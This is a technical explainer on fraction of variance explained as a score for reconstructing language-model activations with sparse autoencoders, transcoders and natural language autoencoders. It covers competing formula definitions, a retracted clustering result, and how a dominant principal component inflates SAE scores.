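# Fraction of variance explained as a measure of activation reconstruction, and when it misleads

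## What fraction of variance explained measures

Fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how closely one set of vectors approximates another. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, use it to grade methods that compress a network's internal state into a form a person can inspect and then rebuild the state from it. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, one that is only as accurate as repeating the average state every time scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

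### Activations, and why researchers rebuild them

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers often use to test their methods, the vector that one layer passes to the next has 768 entries. The later layers compute the prediction of the next token from these vectors. The activations must therefore contain, in some form, anything about the earlier text that affects the prediction, such as its language, its topic, or a bracket that is still open, though a person can't see this information by looking at the numbers.

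Researchers who want to translate a language model's activations into something readable lack ground-truth labels for the model's internal features, so they train their methods on substitute goals, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*. One such goal is reconstruction, in which a second program tries to recover the activation from a short description alone. If it succeeds, the description must carry much of what was in the activation. Checking this requires only the activations, so no labels are needed.

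A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation $x$ as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. Its first half computes a long list of weights $h$, nearly all of them zero, and its second half adds up the corresponding directions plus a fixed vector $b_D$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D$$

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training keeps $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while limiting the non-zero weights, in the hope that each direction will represent something a person can name, such as text inside quotation marks.

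A transcoder is built much like an SAE, but it takes the vector that enters one component of the network and predicts the vector that comes out. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda applied the idea to the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token's vector separately, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose argue for the change on the grounds that an SAE compresses activations without modelling what the component does.

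*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which encodes activations as ordinary text. One language model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation, and another, the reconstructor, outputs a vector using only that description. Training adjusts both models to bring that vector close to the original activation.

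### The formulas

Take $n$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with average $\bar{x}$, and let $\hat{x}_i$ be a method's reconstruction of $x_i$. (For a transcoder, $x_i$ is the component's true output.) The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance between the two:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i\rVert^2$$

The double bars denote the length of a vector, so each term is the sum of the squared differences over all coordinates. The mean baseline is the predictor that ignores its input and returns $\bar{x}$ every time. Its own mean squared error is the total variance of the activations, and FVE compares the two errors:

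$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Many papers report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is $1 - \mathrm{FVE}$, so an FVU above 1 is the same result as an FVE below 0. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) defines FVU this way and explains that it is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, 1 for a reconstruction no better than the mean, and above 1 when the method's error exceeds the variance of the data.

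Four activations with two coordinates each are enough to work the score out by hand. Their mean is (5, 0).

| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared error of the mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (6, 0) | (6, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (5, 3) | (5, 2) | 1 | 9 |
| (5, −3) | (5, −2) | 1 | 9 |
| Total | | 2 | 20 |

The MSE is 2/4 = 0.5 and the baseline's is 20/4 = 5. FVU is 2/20 = 0.10, and FVE is 0.90.

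Dividing by the baseline's error keeps FVE from depending on the scale of the activations. Suppose another layer of the network produces the same four activations ten times larger, (40, 0) and so on, and the method's reconstructions are ten times larger too. Every squared error is then a hundred times as big, so the MSE rises from 0.5 to 50 although the method has done just as well as before. The baseline's error rises by the same factor, so FVE stays at 0.90. Real activations differ in size between layers and between models, so their raw MSEs can't be meaningfully compared. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as the reason for using explained variance as its main measure of reconstruction. Its activations were centred on zero but not rescaled, so the size of the error depended on their scale.

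Even when every activation is rescaled to length 1, the mean squared error (MSE) still has to be compared with a baseline. The baseline's MSE is then $1 - \lVert\bar{x}\rVert^2$, which depends on how tightly the vectors bunch around a common direction. If the mean has length 0.9, the baseline's MSE is 0.19; if the mean has length 0.5, it is 0.75. An MSE of 0.15 would be a poor result in the first case (FVE 0.21) and a good one in the second (FVE 0.80).

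The ratio accounts for the scale and bunching of the activations, but a comparison can still be unfair if one method may use more directions or more words than another, because that makes reconstruction easier. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) warns that comparing errors between SAEs with different numbers of learned directions is unfair for this reason, and the same applies to comparing FVE.

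### From regression to text explanations

The formula is much older than interpretability. Statisticians call it R-squared, or the coefficient of determination, and use it to measure how well a regression fits. It equals one minus the summed squared error of the fitted values divided by the summed squared error of always predicting the average outcome. In regression the outcome is usually a single number, such as a house price. An activation has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so the sums run over coordinates as well as examples, but the formula is otherwise the same.

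Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same comparison to large SAEs in a 2024 paper, published at ICLR in 2025. They trained SAEs on activations from GPT-2 small and a series of models up to GPT-4, rescaling the activations to length 1. They divided each MSE they reported by the error of always predicting the mean activation, and called the result normalised MSE. This is the same quantity as FVU, so a normalised MSE of 0.3 is an FVE of 0.7.

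In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the score to descriptions in plain English. They used the formula above, with the reconstructor's output as $\hat{x}$, and the NLAs they evaluated reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. Some papers define FVE differently. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses the variance of the error instead of its squared size, so a constant offset in the reconstructions does not lower the score.

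### Why the score should not be negative on familiar data

A textbook regression with an intercept never has a negative R-squared on the data it was fitted to, for a general reason that also applies to SAEs, transcoders and NLAs.

Let $f$ be the predictor with the smallest expected squared error on some distribution of activations $D$, out of all the predictors that the method's design allows. Suppose the design also allows a predictor that outputs the same vector whatever its input. One of the candidates is then the constant $\mu$, the mean of $D$. Since $f$ is the best candidate, it does at least as well as that one:

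$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\lVert x - f(x)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\lVert x - \mu\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side is the mean baseline's error. Dividing both sides by it gives an FVU of at most 1, and so an FVE of at least 0. This is because a method that finds nothing useful in its input can still output the mean.

All three kinds of method can ignore their input and return the mean. When every weight in an SAE is zero, its output is the fixed vector $b_D$, which training can set to the mean. A list of zeros incurs no sparsity penalty, so any SAE with a larger error than this constant also has a larger total of error and penalty. The SAE with the smallest total therefore has an error no larger than the constant's. In an NLA, the reconstructor's last step multiplies a vector by a learned matrix and adds a learned constant, so if the matrix were all zeros, it would return the constant for any text.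 Paulo and colleagues start their transcoders at the mean. Before training, they set the output's fixed vector to the average MLP output and set the matrices that would add anything to it to zero. The untrained transcoder is therefore the mean baseline, with an FVE of 0.

The guarantee has two qualifications even on familiar data. Training finds a good predictor, but not provably the best one. Researchers also fit to a finite sample, so fresh activations from the same source can score lower than the ones used in training. For regression, *The out-of-sample $R^2$* (2023) gives the possible range as 0 to 1 on the data used for fitting, and minus infinity to 1 on new data. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) shows that the expected score on new data is in general no higher than the population value, and that it depends on the size of the training sample. A fit to a handful of examples can easily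 score below zero on new data. This is less of a worry for SAEs, since Karvonen and colleagues trained each of theirs on 500 million tokens, and a strongly negative score after that much data probably has some other cause.

The most likely one is a change of distribution. The inequality above applies only to $D$ and puts no limit on the error of $f$ on other distributions. In the four-vector example, the reconstructions fit the rule of copying the first coordinate and keeping two thirds of the second. This rule is plausible, since Gao and colleagues note that a common form of the sparsity penalty shrinks an SAE's weights towards zero. If the activations instead come from another distribution and are (4, 9), (6, 9), (5, 12) and (5, 6), they have the same spread around a new mean of (5, 9). The rule reconstructs them as (4, 6), (6, 6), (5, 8) and (5, 4), with squared errors of 9, 9, 16 and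 4, which total 38. The mean baseline's error is still 20, so FVE falls from 0.90 to −0.90.

Losing a third of the second coordinate added little error when that coordinate stayed around zero, but it adds a lot now that the coordinate stays around nine. The baseline also has an advantage. Standard FVE uses the mean of the activations under test, so the baseline predicts the new average, (5, 9), while the method was fitted only to the old data. Measured against the old average, (5, 0), the same reconstructions would score 0.89. A negative FVE on unfamiliar data therefore means that the method's error was larger than the error from predicting the test set's own mean every time. The method may still have learned something, and its reconstructions may still be related to the activations.

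### What a high score leaves open

"Explained" is used here in the statistical sense, meaning that the reconstructions account for variation in the activations. The formula uses only the activations and their reconstructions. It does not include the text or list of weights from which the reconstructions are produced, or the model's output.

Two sets of reconstructions can have the same FVE but affect the model's output differently. Suppose a second method reconstructs the original four activations as (5, 0), (5, 0), (5, 3) and (5, −3). The errors are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the total is again 2 and FVE is again 0.90. The first set kept all four activations distinct, but this one merges (4, 0) with (6, 0). If later layers use the first coordinate to determine which of two words comes next, the second method has lost the information required for that prediction. FVE weights each direction by how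 much the activations vary along it, not by how much the model's behaviour depends on it. That dependence has to be measured separately, for instance by putting the reconstruction into the running model. Gao and colleagues do this because, they say, an SAE that reconstructs imperfectly may miss the features most relevant to behaviour.

A high FVE also doesn't make the compressed version readable. Karvonen and colleagues include a baseline from principal component analysis in their tests, which re-expresses each activation along as many new directions as it has coordinates. It reconstructs perfectly, for an FVE of 1, but leaves the reader with as many numbers as before. Both papers also mention a hypothetical SAE with unlimited directions that uses only one per activation. It could reconstruct everything exactly by giving each activation its own direction, but nobody would learn anything from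 it. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient" for judging SAEs. That seems about right for FVE too, though how much reconstruction is necessary depends on what the SAE is for.

With NLAs the gap is easier to overlook, since their output already looks like an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the training objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In some of their early runs, the text became garbled as FVE rose. They responded by first training both models on summaries of ordinary passages, so that the verbalizer would start from coherent prose.

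A verbalizer's descriptions can be coherent but false without lowering the FVE. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "Paris" whenever the text was about Rome and "Rome" whenever it was about Paris, and the reconstructor learned to map each word back to the right activation. Every description would name the wrong city, but the FVE would be the same as if they were all correct.

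## How different formulas score the same reconstruction

Stefan Heimersheim, then at Apollo Research, reported on LessWrong that a very simple method explained up to 90% of the variance in a language model's activations. He later withdrew the claim because he had left a step out of his calculation and had compared his results with scores from a different formula with the same name.

Heimersheim used K-means clustering to test whether the high FVE of SAEs is evidence that activations are sums of a few meaningful directions. K-means sorts activations into a fixed number of groups and reconstructs each activation as the average of its group, much like an SAE that may use only one direction at a time. If SAEs score well just because activations fall into clumps, clustering should score well too.

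He tried this on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a small language model whose activations have 512 coordinates. He compared the results with SAE scores from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features and evaluations. By those scores, only SAEs that used more than 100 directions per activation did as well as clustering.

Josh Engels, another researcher, tried to reproduce the result and reached only 60%. In the replies to *StefanHex's Shortform*, the thread where Heimersheim had posted, Engels traced part of the gap to the denominator, where Heimersheim had not subtracted the mean activation before summing the squares. When Engels skipped this step too, his figure rose to 72%. Heimersheim then reported his scores under both the original and the corrected calculation.

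| Layer | Clusters | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.889 | 0.857 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 0.902 | 0.874 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 0.804 | 0.720 |
| 4 | 16,384 | 0.826 | 0.751 |

The unexplained fraction grew by a factor of 1.29 in both rows for layer 3 and by 1.43 in both rows for layer 4. We would expect the same factor in both rows of a layer if the clusters' errors stayed the same and only the total they were divided by shrank. If so, the mean baseline, which should score 0, would have scored about 0.22 on layer 3 and 0.30 on layer 4 under the original calculation.

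Heimersheim called this the minor error. The major error was that he compared clusters scored with one definition of explained variance to SAEs scored with another. His final range for clustering, 72 to 87%, matches the corrected column above, so the change of definition must have mainly affected the SAE scores. When all the scores used the same definition, clustering did about as well as basic SAEs and worse than the better ones, which often exceed 90%. He concluded that the result was not evidence for or against SAEs.

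The number needs a further control before we can learn much from it about the structure of activations. Heimersheim tentatively got 70 to 85% from clustering random data, though he hadn't checked that code and told readers not to trust it. If his result holds up, a score in that range would be unremarkable for any method that uses thousands of clusters.

### Ratio of totals or average of ratios

Heimersheim followed the correction with a notice that people use different definitions of explained variance. Write $e_i$ for the squared error on activation $i$, and $v_i$ for that activation's squared distance from the mean. He contrasted these two versions of FVU:

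$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{totals}} = \frac{\sum_i e_i}{\sum_i v_i}, \qquad \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{e_i}{v_i}$$

The ratio of totals is the standard definition, and papers such as *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) write it out in full. Heimersheim found that SAEBench and SAELens, a software library for SAEs, used the average of ratios instead. SAEBench is the evaluation suite of Karvonen and colleagues. Chanin calls it the de facto standard in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, so its choice of formula affects many scores. *Tree SAE* (2026), a paper on SAEs with a hierarchy of features, computes the variance explained for each token and then averages over 128,000 tokens, which seems to be an average of ratios too.

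People in the thread took some time to agree on what the code did. One reader pointed to lines that sum the errors and the baseline's errors separately before dividing, which looks like the ratio of totals. Heimersheim replied that this sum runs over the coordinates of one activation. The code stores a ratio for each activation, and a later line averages those ratios. Another commenter thought this had to be a bug, because the result isn't a fraction of the variance and the denominators can be close to zero. Heimersheim thought people considered both formulas legitimate, and he contacted SAEBench's developers about changing their formula or offering both.

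The ratio of totals is itself an average of the same ratios, but a weighted one:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{totals}} = \frac{\sum_i v_i\,(e_i/v_i)}{\sum_i v_i}$$

The ratio of totals gives more weight to activations far from the mean, because their $v_i$ is larger. The plain average weights every activation equally, so activations near the mean affect it more than they affect the ratio of totals.

The four activations from the background example, (4, 0), (6, 0), (5, 3) and (5, −3), show how much the choice of formula can matter. Their squared distances from the mean are 1, 1, 9 and 9. The method that kept the first coordinate and shrank the second had an FVE of 0.90. Its squared errors were 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the ratios of squared error to squared distance are 0, 0, 1/9 and 1/9, which average 0.056, for an FVE of 0.944. The method that merged (4, 0) with (6, 0) and reproduced the other two exactly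 also had an FVE of 0.90, but its ratios are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so averaging them gives an FVE of 0.50.

A single activation can also distort the average. Suppose one activation out of a thousand lies only 0.1 from the mean and a method reconstructs it with a squared error of 1. Its ratio is 1/0.01 = 100, which adds 0.1 to the FVU of the whole set. Such activations are probably rare in spaces with hundreds of coordinates, but a reader could not detect them from the average alone. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its metrics as well as the mean, so a reader may notice a skewed distribution.

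In practice the disagreement was milder than in the toy case. Heimersheim computed both scores for a range of SAEs and found them roughly proportional within each layer, although the factor differed between layers 3 and 4. This is what happens if the size of a method's errors is unrelated to how far the activations lie from the mean. The average of ratios is then larger than the ratio of totals by a factor of

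$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i\right)\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1}{v_i}\right),$$

which depends on the activations and not on the method. For the four toy activations the factor is 5 × 0.556 = 2.78. Ranking SAEs on one layer should therefore usually come out the same under either formula, as long as every score uses the same one. Comparing layers, or comparing a new result with a published one, is riskier, and that was Heimersheim's original mistake.

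Crosscoders, relatives of the SAE that reconstruct several layers at once, also require a choice of what to add up before dividing. A reader in the thread asked whether to join the layers' vectors together and compute one score. Another advised against it, because the vectors' length and variance can differ greatly between layers. If one layer's activations were ten times larger than another's, they would carry a hundred times the weight in the combined total, and the score would hardly depend on the layer with smaller activations.

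### Other scores called explained variance

Heimersheim's first calculation is an example of an uncentred score, which divides the total squared error by the total squared length of the activations:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2}$$

Dividing the squared error by the total squared length of the activations compares a method with always predicting a vector of zeros, which is much easier to beat when the activations share a large mean. The squared lengths of the four toy activations add up to 120, so the shrinking method scores 1 − 2/120 = 0.983 and the mean baseline scores 1 − 20/120 = 0.833. Anyone who assumed that an uninformative prediction scores 0 would think the mean baseline had captured most of the information in the activations.

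*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses the variance of the errors in the numerator instead of their squared size. The two differ by the square of the average error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i\rVert^2 \;=\; \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j - \hat{x}_j) \;+\; \lVert \bar{x} - \bar{\hat{x}}\rVert^2$$

Here $j$ runs over coordinates and $\bar{\hat{x}}$ is the average reconstruction. If every reconstruction is off by the same vector, all of the error is in the last term, which the variance of the errors leaves out. Adding 3 to the first coordinate of every reconstruction from the shrinking method raises its total squared error from 2 to 38. Standard FVE falls from 0.90 to −0.90, while the residual-variance version stays at 0.90. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* defines MSE alongside the residual-variance version, which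 is sensible because MSE includes constant offsets.

A more forgiving formula uses correlation. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) trains SAEs on the text-to-image model FLUX.1. Its formula for "variance explained" squares the correlation between each coordinate's true and reconstructed values. As printed, the formula sums these squares without dividing by the number of coordinates, so a perfect reconstruction would score that number instead of 1. The intended formula is presumably the average.

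Squared correlation and FVE are easy to confuse because they coincide in the textbook case. For a single coordinate, the squared correlation equals the FVE that the reconstruction would have after the best possible rescaling and shift:

$$r_j^2 = \max_{a,\,b}\left[\,1 - \frac{\sum_i (x_{ij} - a - b\,\hat{x}_{ij})^2}{\sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)^2}\right]$$

A least-squares regression with an intercept already has the best scale and offset for the data it was fitted to, so its squared correlation equals its FVE on that data. An SAE or an NLA may not, and its squared correlation in a coordinate can be higher than its FVE but never lower. The shrinking method returns two thirds of the second coordinate, so the correlation is perfect and the average squared correlation is 1.0. The shift by 3 also leaves the average at 1.0.

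Shabalin and colleagues also define FVU in the usual way and use it as the loss for ITDA, a method that builds its list of directions from actual activations. One minus this FVU is not the same as the "variance explained" from their other formula, even for the same reconstruction.

The table shows what each formula gives for the toy reconstructions.

| Formula | Shrinking method | Merging method | Mean baseline | Shrinking method shifted by 3 |
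|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of totals | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Average of ratios | 0.944 | 0.50 | 0 | −4.06 |
| Uncentred | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.683 |
| Variance of the errors | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Average squared correlation | 1.0 | 0.50 | undefined | 1.0 |

The merging method always returns 5 for the first coordinate. Correlation with a constant is undefined, so the 0.50 in the last row counts that coordinate as zero. This score is lower than 0.90 because the formula weights both coordinates equally. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that standard FVE weights each direction by its variance. Here, the first coordinate has only a tenth of the variance. Heimersheim mentions a version that averages the FVUs of the individual coordinates, which would penalise the merging method in the same way.

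Even the standard formula can give different scores, depending on which activations are averaged for the baseline. *FineScope* (2025) trains its SAEs with FVU as the loss, to make errors comparable across layers, and uses the mean of each small batch of training activations as the baseline. Activations in a batch vary less around the batch mean than around the true mean. With $B$ independent activations, the expected variance around the batch mean is $(B-1)/B$ of the true variance, which is half for a batch of two and nearly all of it for a batch of several thousand.

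"Variance explained" can also refer to the variance of something other than the activations. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) studies a transformer trained on artificial sentences generated from a known tree of hidden variables. A linear probe predicts a hidden variable from an activation, and its score is the fraction of the variable's variance that the prediction recovers. Predicting the activation from the variables instead gives the fraction of the activation's variance that each variable accounts for. For one variable in the third layer, the probe recovered essentially all of its variance, although the variable accounted for no more than about 10% of the activation's variance. Both numbers are correct, since a variable can account for little of an activation's variance and still be predicted perfectly if it doesn't share its directions with other variables.

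### Mean squared error

On a fixed set of activations, MSE and standard FVE always rank methods in the same order, because the baseline's error is the same for every method. MSE is enough for choosing between two SAEs trained on the same layer, and most SAEs minimise it in training.

Outside that setting the number is hard to interpret, because it depends on the scale of the activations. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post about training SAEs on several layers at once, finds that the average and spread of activation lengths in GPT-2 small differ from layer to layer, with similar effects in the newer models LLaMA-2 and Gemma. The post reports higher losses in deeper layers, where activations were longer, but a higher loss there need not mean that the SAE captured less.

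Papers also compute MSE in more than one way. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* sums the squared differences over all coordinates, while Shabalin and colleagues divide that sum by the number of coordinates. For GPT-2 small, with 768 coordinates, the first figure is 768 times the second. FVE is the same either way, as long as the numerator and denominator use the same convention.

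Unlike FVE, MSE doesn't automatically improve when the test set is more varied. The four shifted activations from the background example have the same spread as the four toy activations, but around (5, 9). Suppose a method has an MSE of 0.5 on each group, and so an FVE of 0.90 on each. Pooling the groups moves the overall mean to (5, 4.5), far from both groups, which raises the baseline's MSE from 5 to 25.25. The method's FVE rises to 0.98, although no reconstruction has improved. A method that only identified the group and returned its mean would have an FVE of 0.80. K-means with two clusters would do this, which helps explain how clustering can reach a high FVE when activations form distinct groups.

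### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores lengths. It's easy to read, since 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and it has no denominator to argue about. It is a reasonable choice when only the direction matters, for example when the next component rescales every vector to a standard length before using it. But a cosine that looks high can be worse than the mean baseline, and the reason is simplest to see when activations and reconstructions all have length 1. The squared error then depends only on the cosine:

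$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert\hat{x}\rVert^2 - 2\,x\cdot\hat{x} = 2(1 - \cos\theta)$$

The mean baseline's error is $1 - \lVert\bar{x}\rVert^2$, so with $\bar{c}$ as the average cosine,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{2(1-\bar{c})}{1 - \lVert\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Suppose the mean has a squared length of 0.8, which means the activations cluster fairly tightly around one direction. The baseline's error is then 0.2. A method with an average cosine of 0.88 has an error of 0.24, so its FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.2 = −0.2. It would need an average cosine above 0.9 to do better than the baseline. In general the threshold is $(1 + \lVert\bar{x}\rVert^2)/2$, so what counts as a good cosine similarity depends on the layer.

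A method forced to output vectors of length 1 can't output the mean of a set of unit vectors, which is shorter than 1 unless they are all identical. In this case the mean's length is √0.8, or about 0.894. The argument that FVE should not be negative on familiar data therefore no longer applies. The best constant the method can return is the mean rescaled to length 1, which has an average cosine of 0.894 with the activations and an error of 0.211, giving an FVE of about −0.06.

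For a mean of length $\ell$, the score of this constant is $-(1-\ell)/(1+\ell)$. The penalty is small when activations bunch tightly and large when they don't:

| Squared length of the mean | Cosine needed to beat the mean baseline | Cosine of the mean's direction | FVE of the mean's direction at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.447 | −0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.707 | −0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.894 | −0.06 |
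| 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.975 | −0.01 |

A slightly negative FVE from unit-length reconstructions may thus come from a method that has learned only the average direction. Choosing a better length removes the penalty. If a reconstruction's direction has cosine $c$ with a unit-length activation, the error is smallest, at $1 - c^2$, when the reconstruction has length $c$. At that length, the mean's direction scores exactly 0, and the method with a cosine of 0.88 improves from −0.20 to −0.13. Its directions are still worse than the mean's, but rescaling to unit length caused about a third of its apparent deficit.

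When activations differ in length, cosine similarity can miss errors that every squared-error formula would count. The merging method reconstructs both (4, 0) and (6, 0) as (5, 0), which erases the difference between them, but its cosine is exactly 1 on all four toy activations because these vectors all point the same way. The shrinking method with its reconstructions shifted by 3 has an FVE of −0.90 but an average cosine of 0.978, and the mean baseline averages 0.929. A researcher who reports cosines should at least include the mean baseline's cosine. The ratio of reconstruction length to activation length, which *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* tracks during training, would also help to catch a method that gets directions right but lengths wrong.

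William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel found in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) that a few outlier dimensions can dominate the cosine similarity between a language model's embeddings, the vectors it computes for words in context. Suppose an activation has 768 coordinates, one of them always 100 and the rest randomly 1 or −1. A reconstruction that gets the large coordinate right and guesses the others at random has a cosine similarity of about 10,000/10,767, or 0.93, with the original. Its FVE is about −1, because subtracting the mean removes the constant coordinate and leaves only the guesses. If the large coordinate varies from one activation to the next, it can dominate FVE too, because it may account for most of the variance.

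## One direction that holds most of the variance

In the middle layers of many language models, a single direction holds between 70 and 99.9% of the activation variance. A method that reconstructs this direction accurately can have an FVE close to 1 even if it reconstructs everything else poorly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan) measures how much this inflates the scores of SAEs.

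### Massive activations

The direction comes from a few extreme values. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few coordinates, on a few tokens, are thousands of times larger than the rest. They called these values massive activations, using "activation" to mean a single coordinate, not the whole vector. By their loose definition, a massive activation is larger than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median size in its layer. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. The massive values always appeared in the same two coordinates, on the first token of the text and on the first full stop or newline.

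The massive values also barely change between texts. Over 100 texts, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues replaced the massive values with their averages, the model predicted text as well as before. When they set the values to zero, its predictions collapsed. Sun and colleagues concluded that the model uses these values as constants. Later tokens also attend mostly to the tokens that carry them.

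The massive value can account for most of the variance even though it barely changes among the tokens that have it, because FVE measures variance over all tokens and most tokens don't have it. Suppose one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 in some coordinate and the others have 0 there. The variance of that coordinate is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900. If the other 767 coordinates have a variance of 1 each, this one coordinate holds 93% of the total.

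Massive values in different coordinates tend to occur on the same tokens, so they add up to one direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the first token's activation points almost the same way for every input once the massive values have appeared. That direction is the first principal component (PC1), along which the activations vary most. Delisle and Tan found that PC1's share of the variance in Pythia-160M rose from 5% before the first layer to 93% by layer 3, then fell to 45% by layer 10. In untrained copies of the model, it stayed around 4 to 5%, so the model acquires this direction during training.

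### Splitting the score along PC1

Let $v$ be a vector of length 1 along PC1, and let $e_i = x_i - \hat{x}_i$ be the error on activation $i$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of $e_i$ is the square of its component along $v$ plus the squared length of what remains, $e_i^{\perp}$. The deviations from the mean split in the same way. Let $T$ be the total squared deviation and $T_1$ the part of it along $v$. Then

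$$\frac{\sum_i \lVert e_i\rVert^2}{T} = \frac{T_1}{T}\cdot\frac{\sum_i (v\cdot e_i)^2}{T_1} + \frac{T-T_1}{T}\cdot\frac{\sum_i \lVert e_i^{\perp}\rVert^2}{T-T_1}$$

The left side is the ordinary FVU. The fraction $T_1/T$ is PC1's share of the variance, written $w_1$, and the ratios it multiplies and leaves over are the FVU along PC1 and the FVU of everything else:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{rest}}$$

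An SAE trained on these activations usually reconstructs PC1 almost exactly, because errors there would dominate its training loss. The first term is then close to zero, which leaves

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{rest}}}{\mathrm{FVU}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

If PC1 holds 99% of the variance and an SAE leaves 30% of the rest unexplained, its FVU is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003 and its FVE is 99.7%. Halving the remaining error would raise the FVE only to 99.85%. Returning just the mean plus the correct PC1 component, which takes one number per activation, would give an FVE of 99%.

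### What the SAEs left unexplained

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on a middle layer of each of ten models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1-70B. The SAEs kept the 64 largest weights for each activation and set the others to zero, and they had four times as many learned directions as the activations had coordinates. They were trained on 5 million tokens from WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, in passages of at most 128 tokens. For most models, Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs from different random starting points, or seeds. They scored nine of the models on 200,000 tokens of test text.

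| Model | PC1's share of variance | Reported FVE | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 23% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 98.97% | 15% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.72% | 28% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 97.96% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 21% |
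| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 22% |

The reported scores follow PC1's share almost exactly, and only Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B are out of order. They say little about the rest of the activation. The Qwen SAEs have the highest FVE in the table and the worst reconstruction outside PC1, where their error is about 890 times what the reported score suggests. The approximation above predicted the ratio to within 0.2% for every model. (The paper's text gives the range of the last column as 12 to 33%, and the low end seems to come from a second evaluation in which Pythia-70M left 11.6%.)

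These SAEs still did much better outside PC1 than principal component analysis, which Delisle and Tan used as a baseline in two versions. The fixed version described every activation by its components along the next 64 principal directions after PC1. The adaptive version chose the 64 directions with the largest components separately for each activation. On GPT-2, the fixed version left 54% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, the adaptive version 36%, and the SAE 14%. On Qwen, the figures were 59%, 47% and 32%.

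This difference would be barely visible in ordinary FVE. With PC1 included, the fixed directions would explain roughly 99.93% of the variance in Qwen, 0.03 percentage points less than the SAE.

PC1 may also account for part of the 86 to 87% of the variance that Heimersheim's clusters explained in layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 82% of the variance at about the same depth in a close variant of that model. Two clusters, one for tokens with massive values and one for all other tokens, could capture most of that 82%. PC1's share depends on the text and on whether the first token is included, so it may have been smaller in Heimersheim's data.

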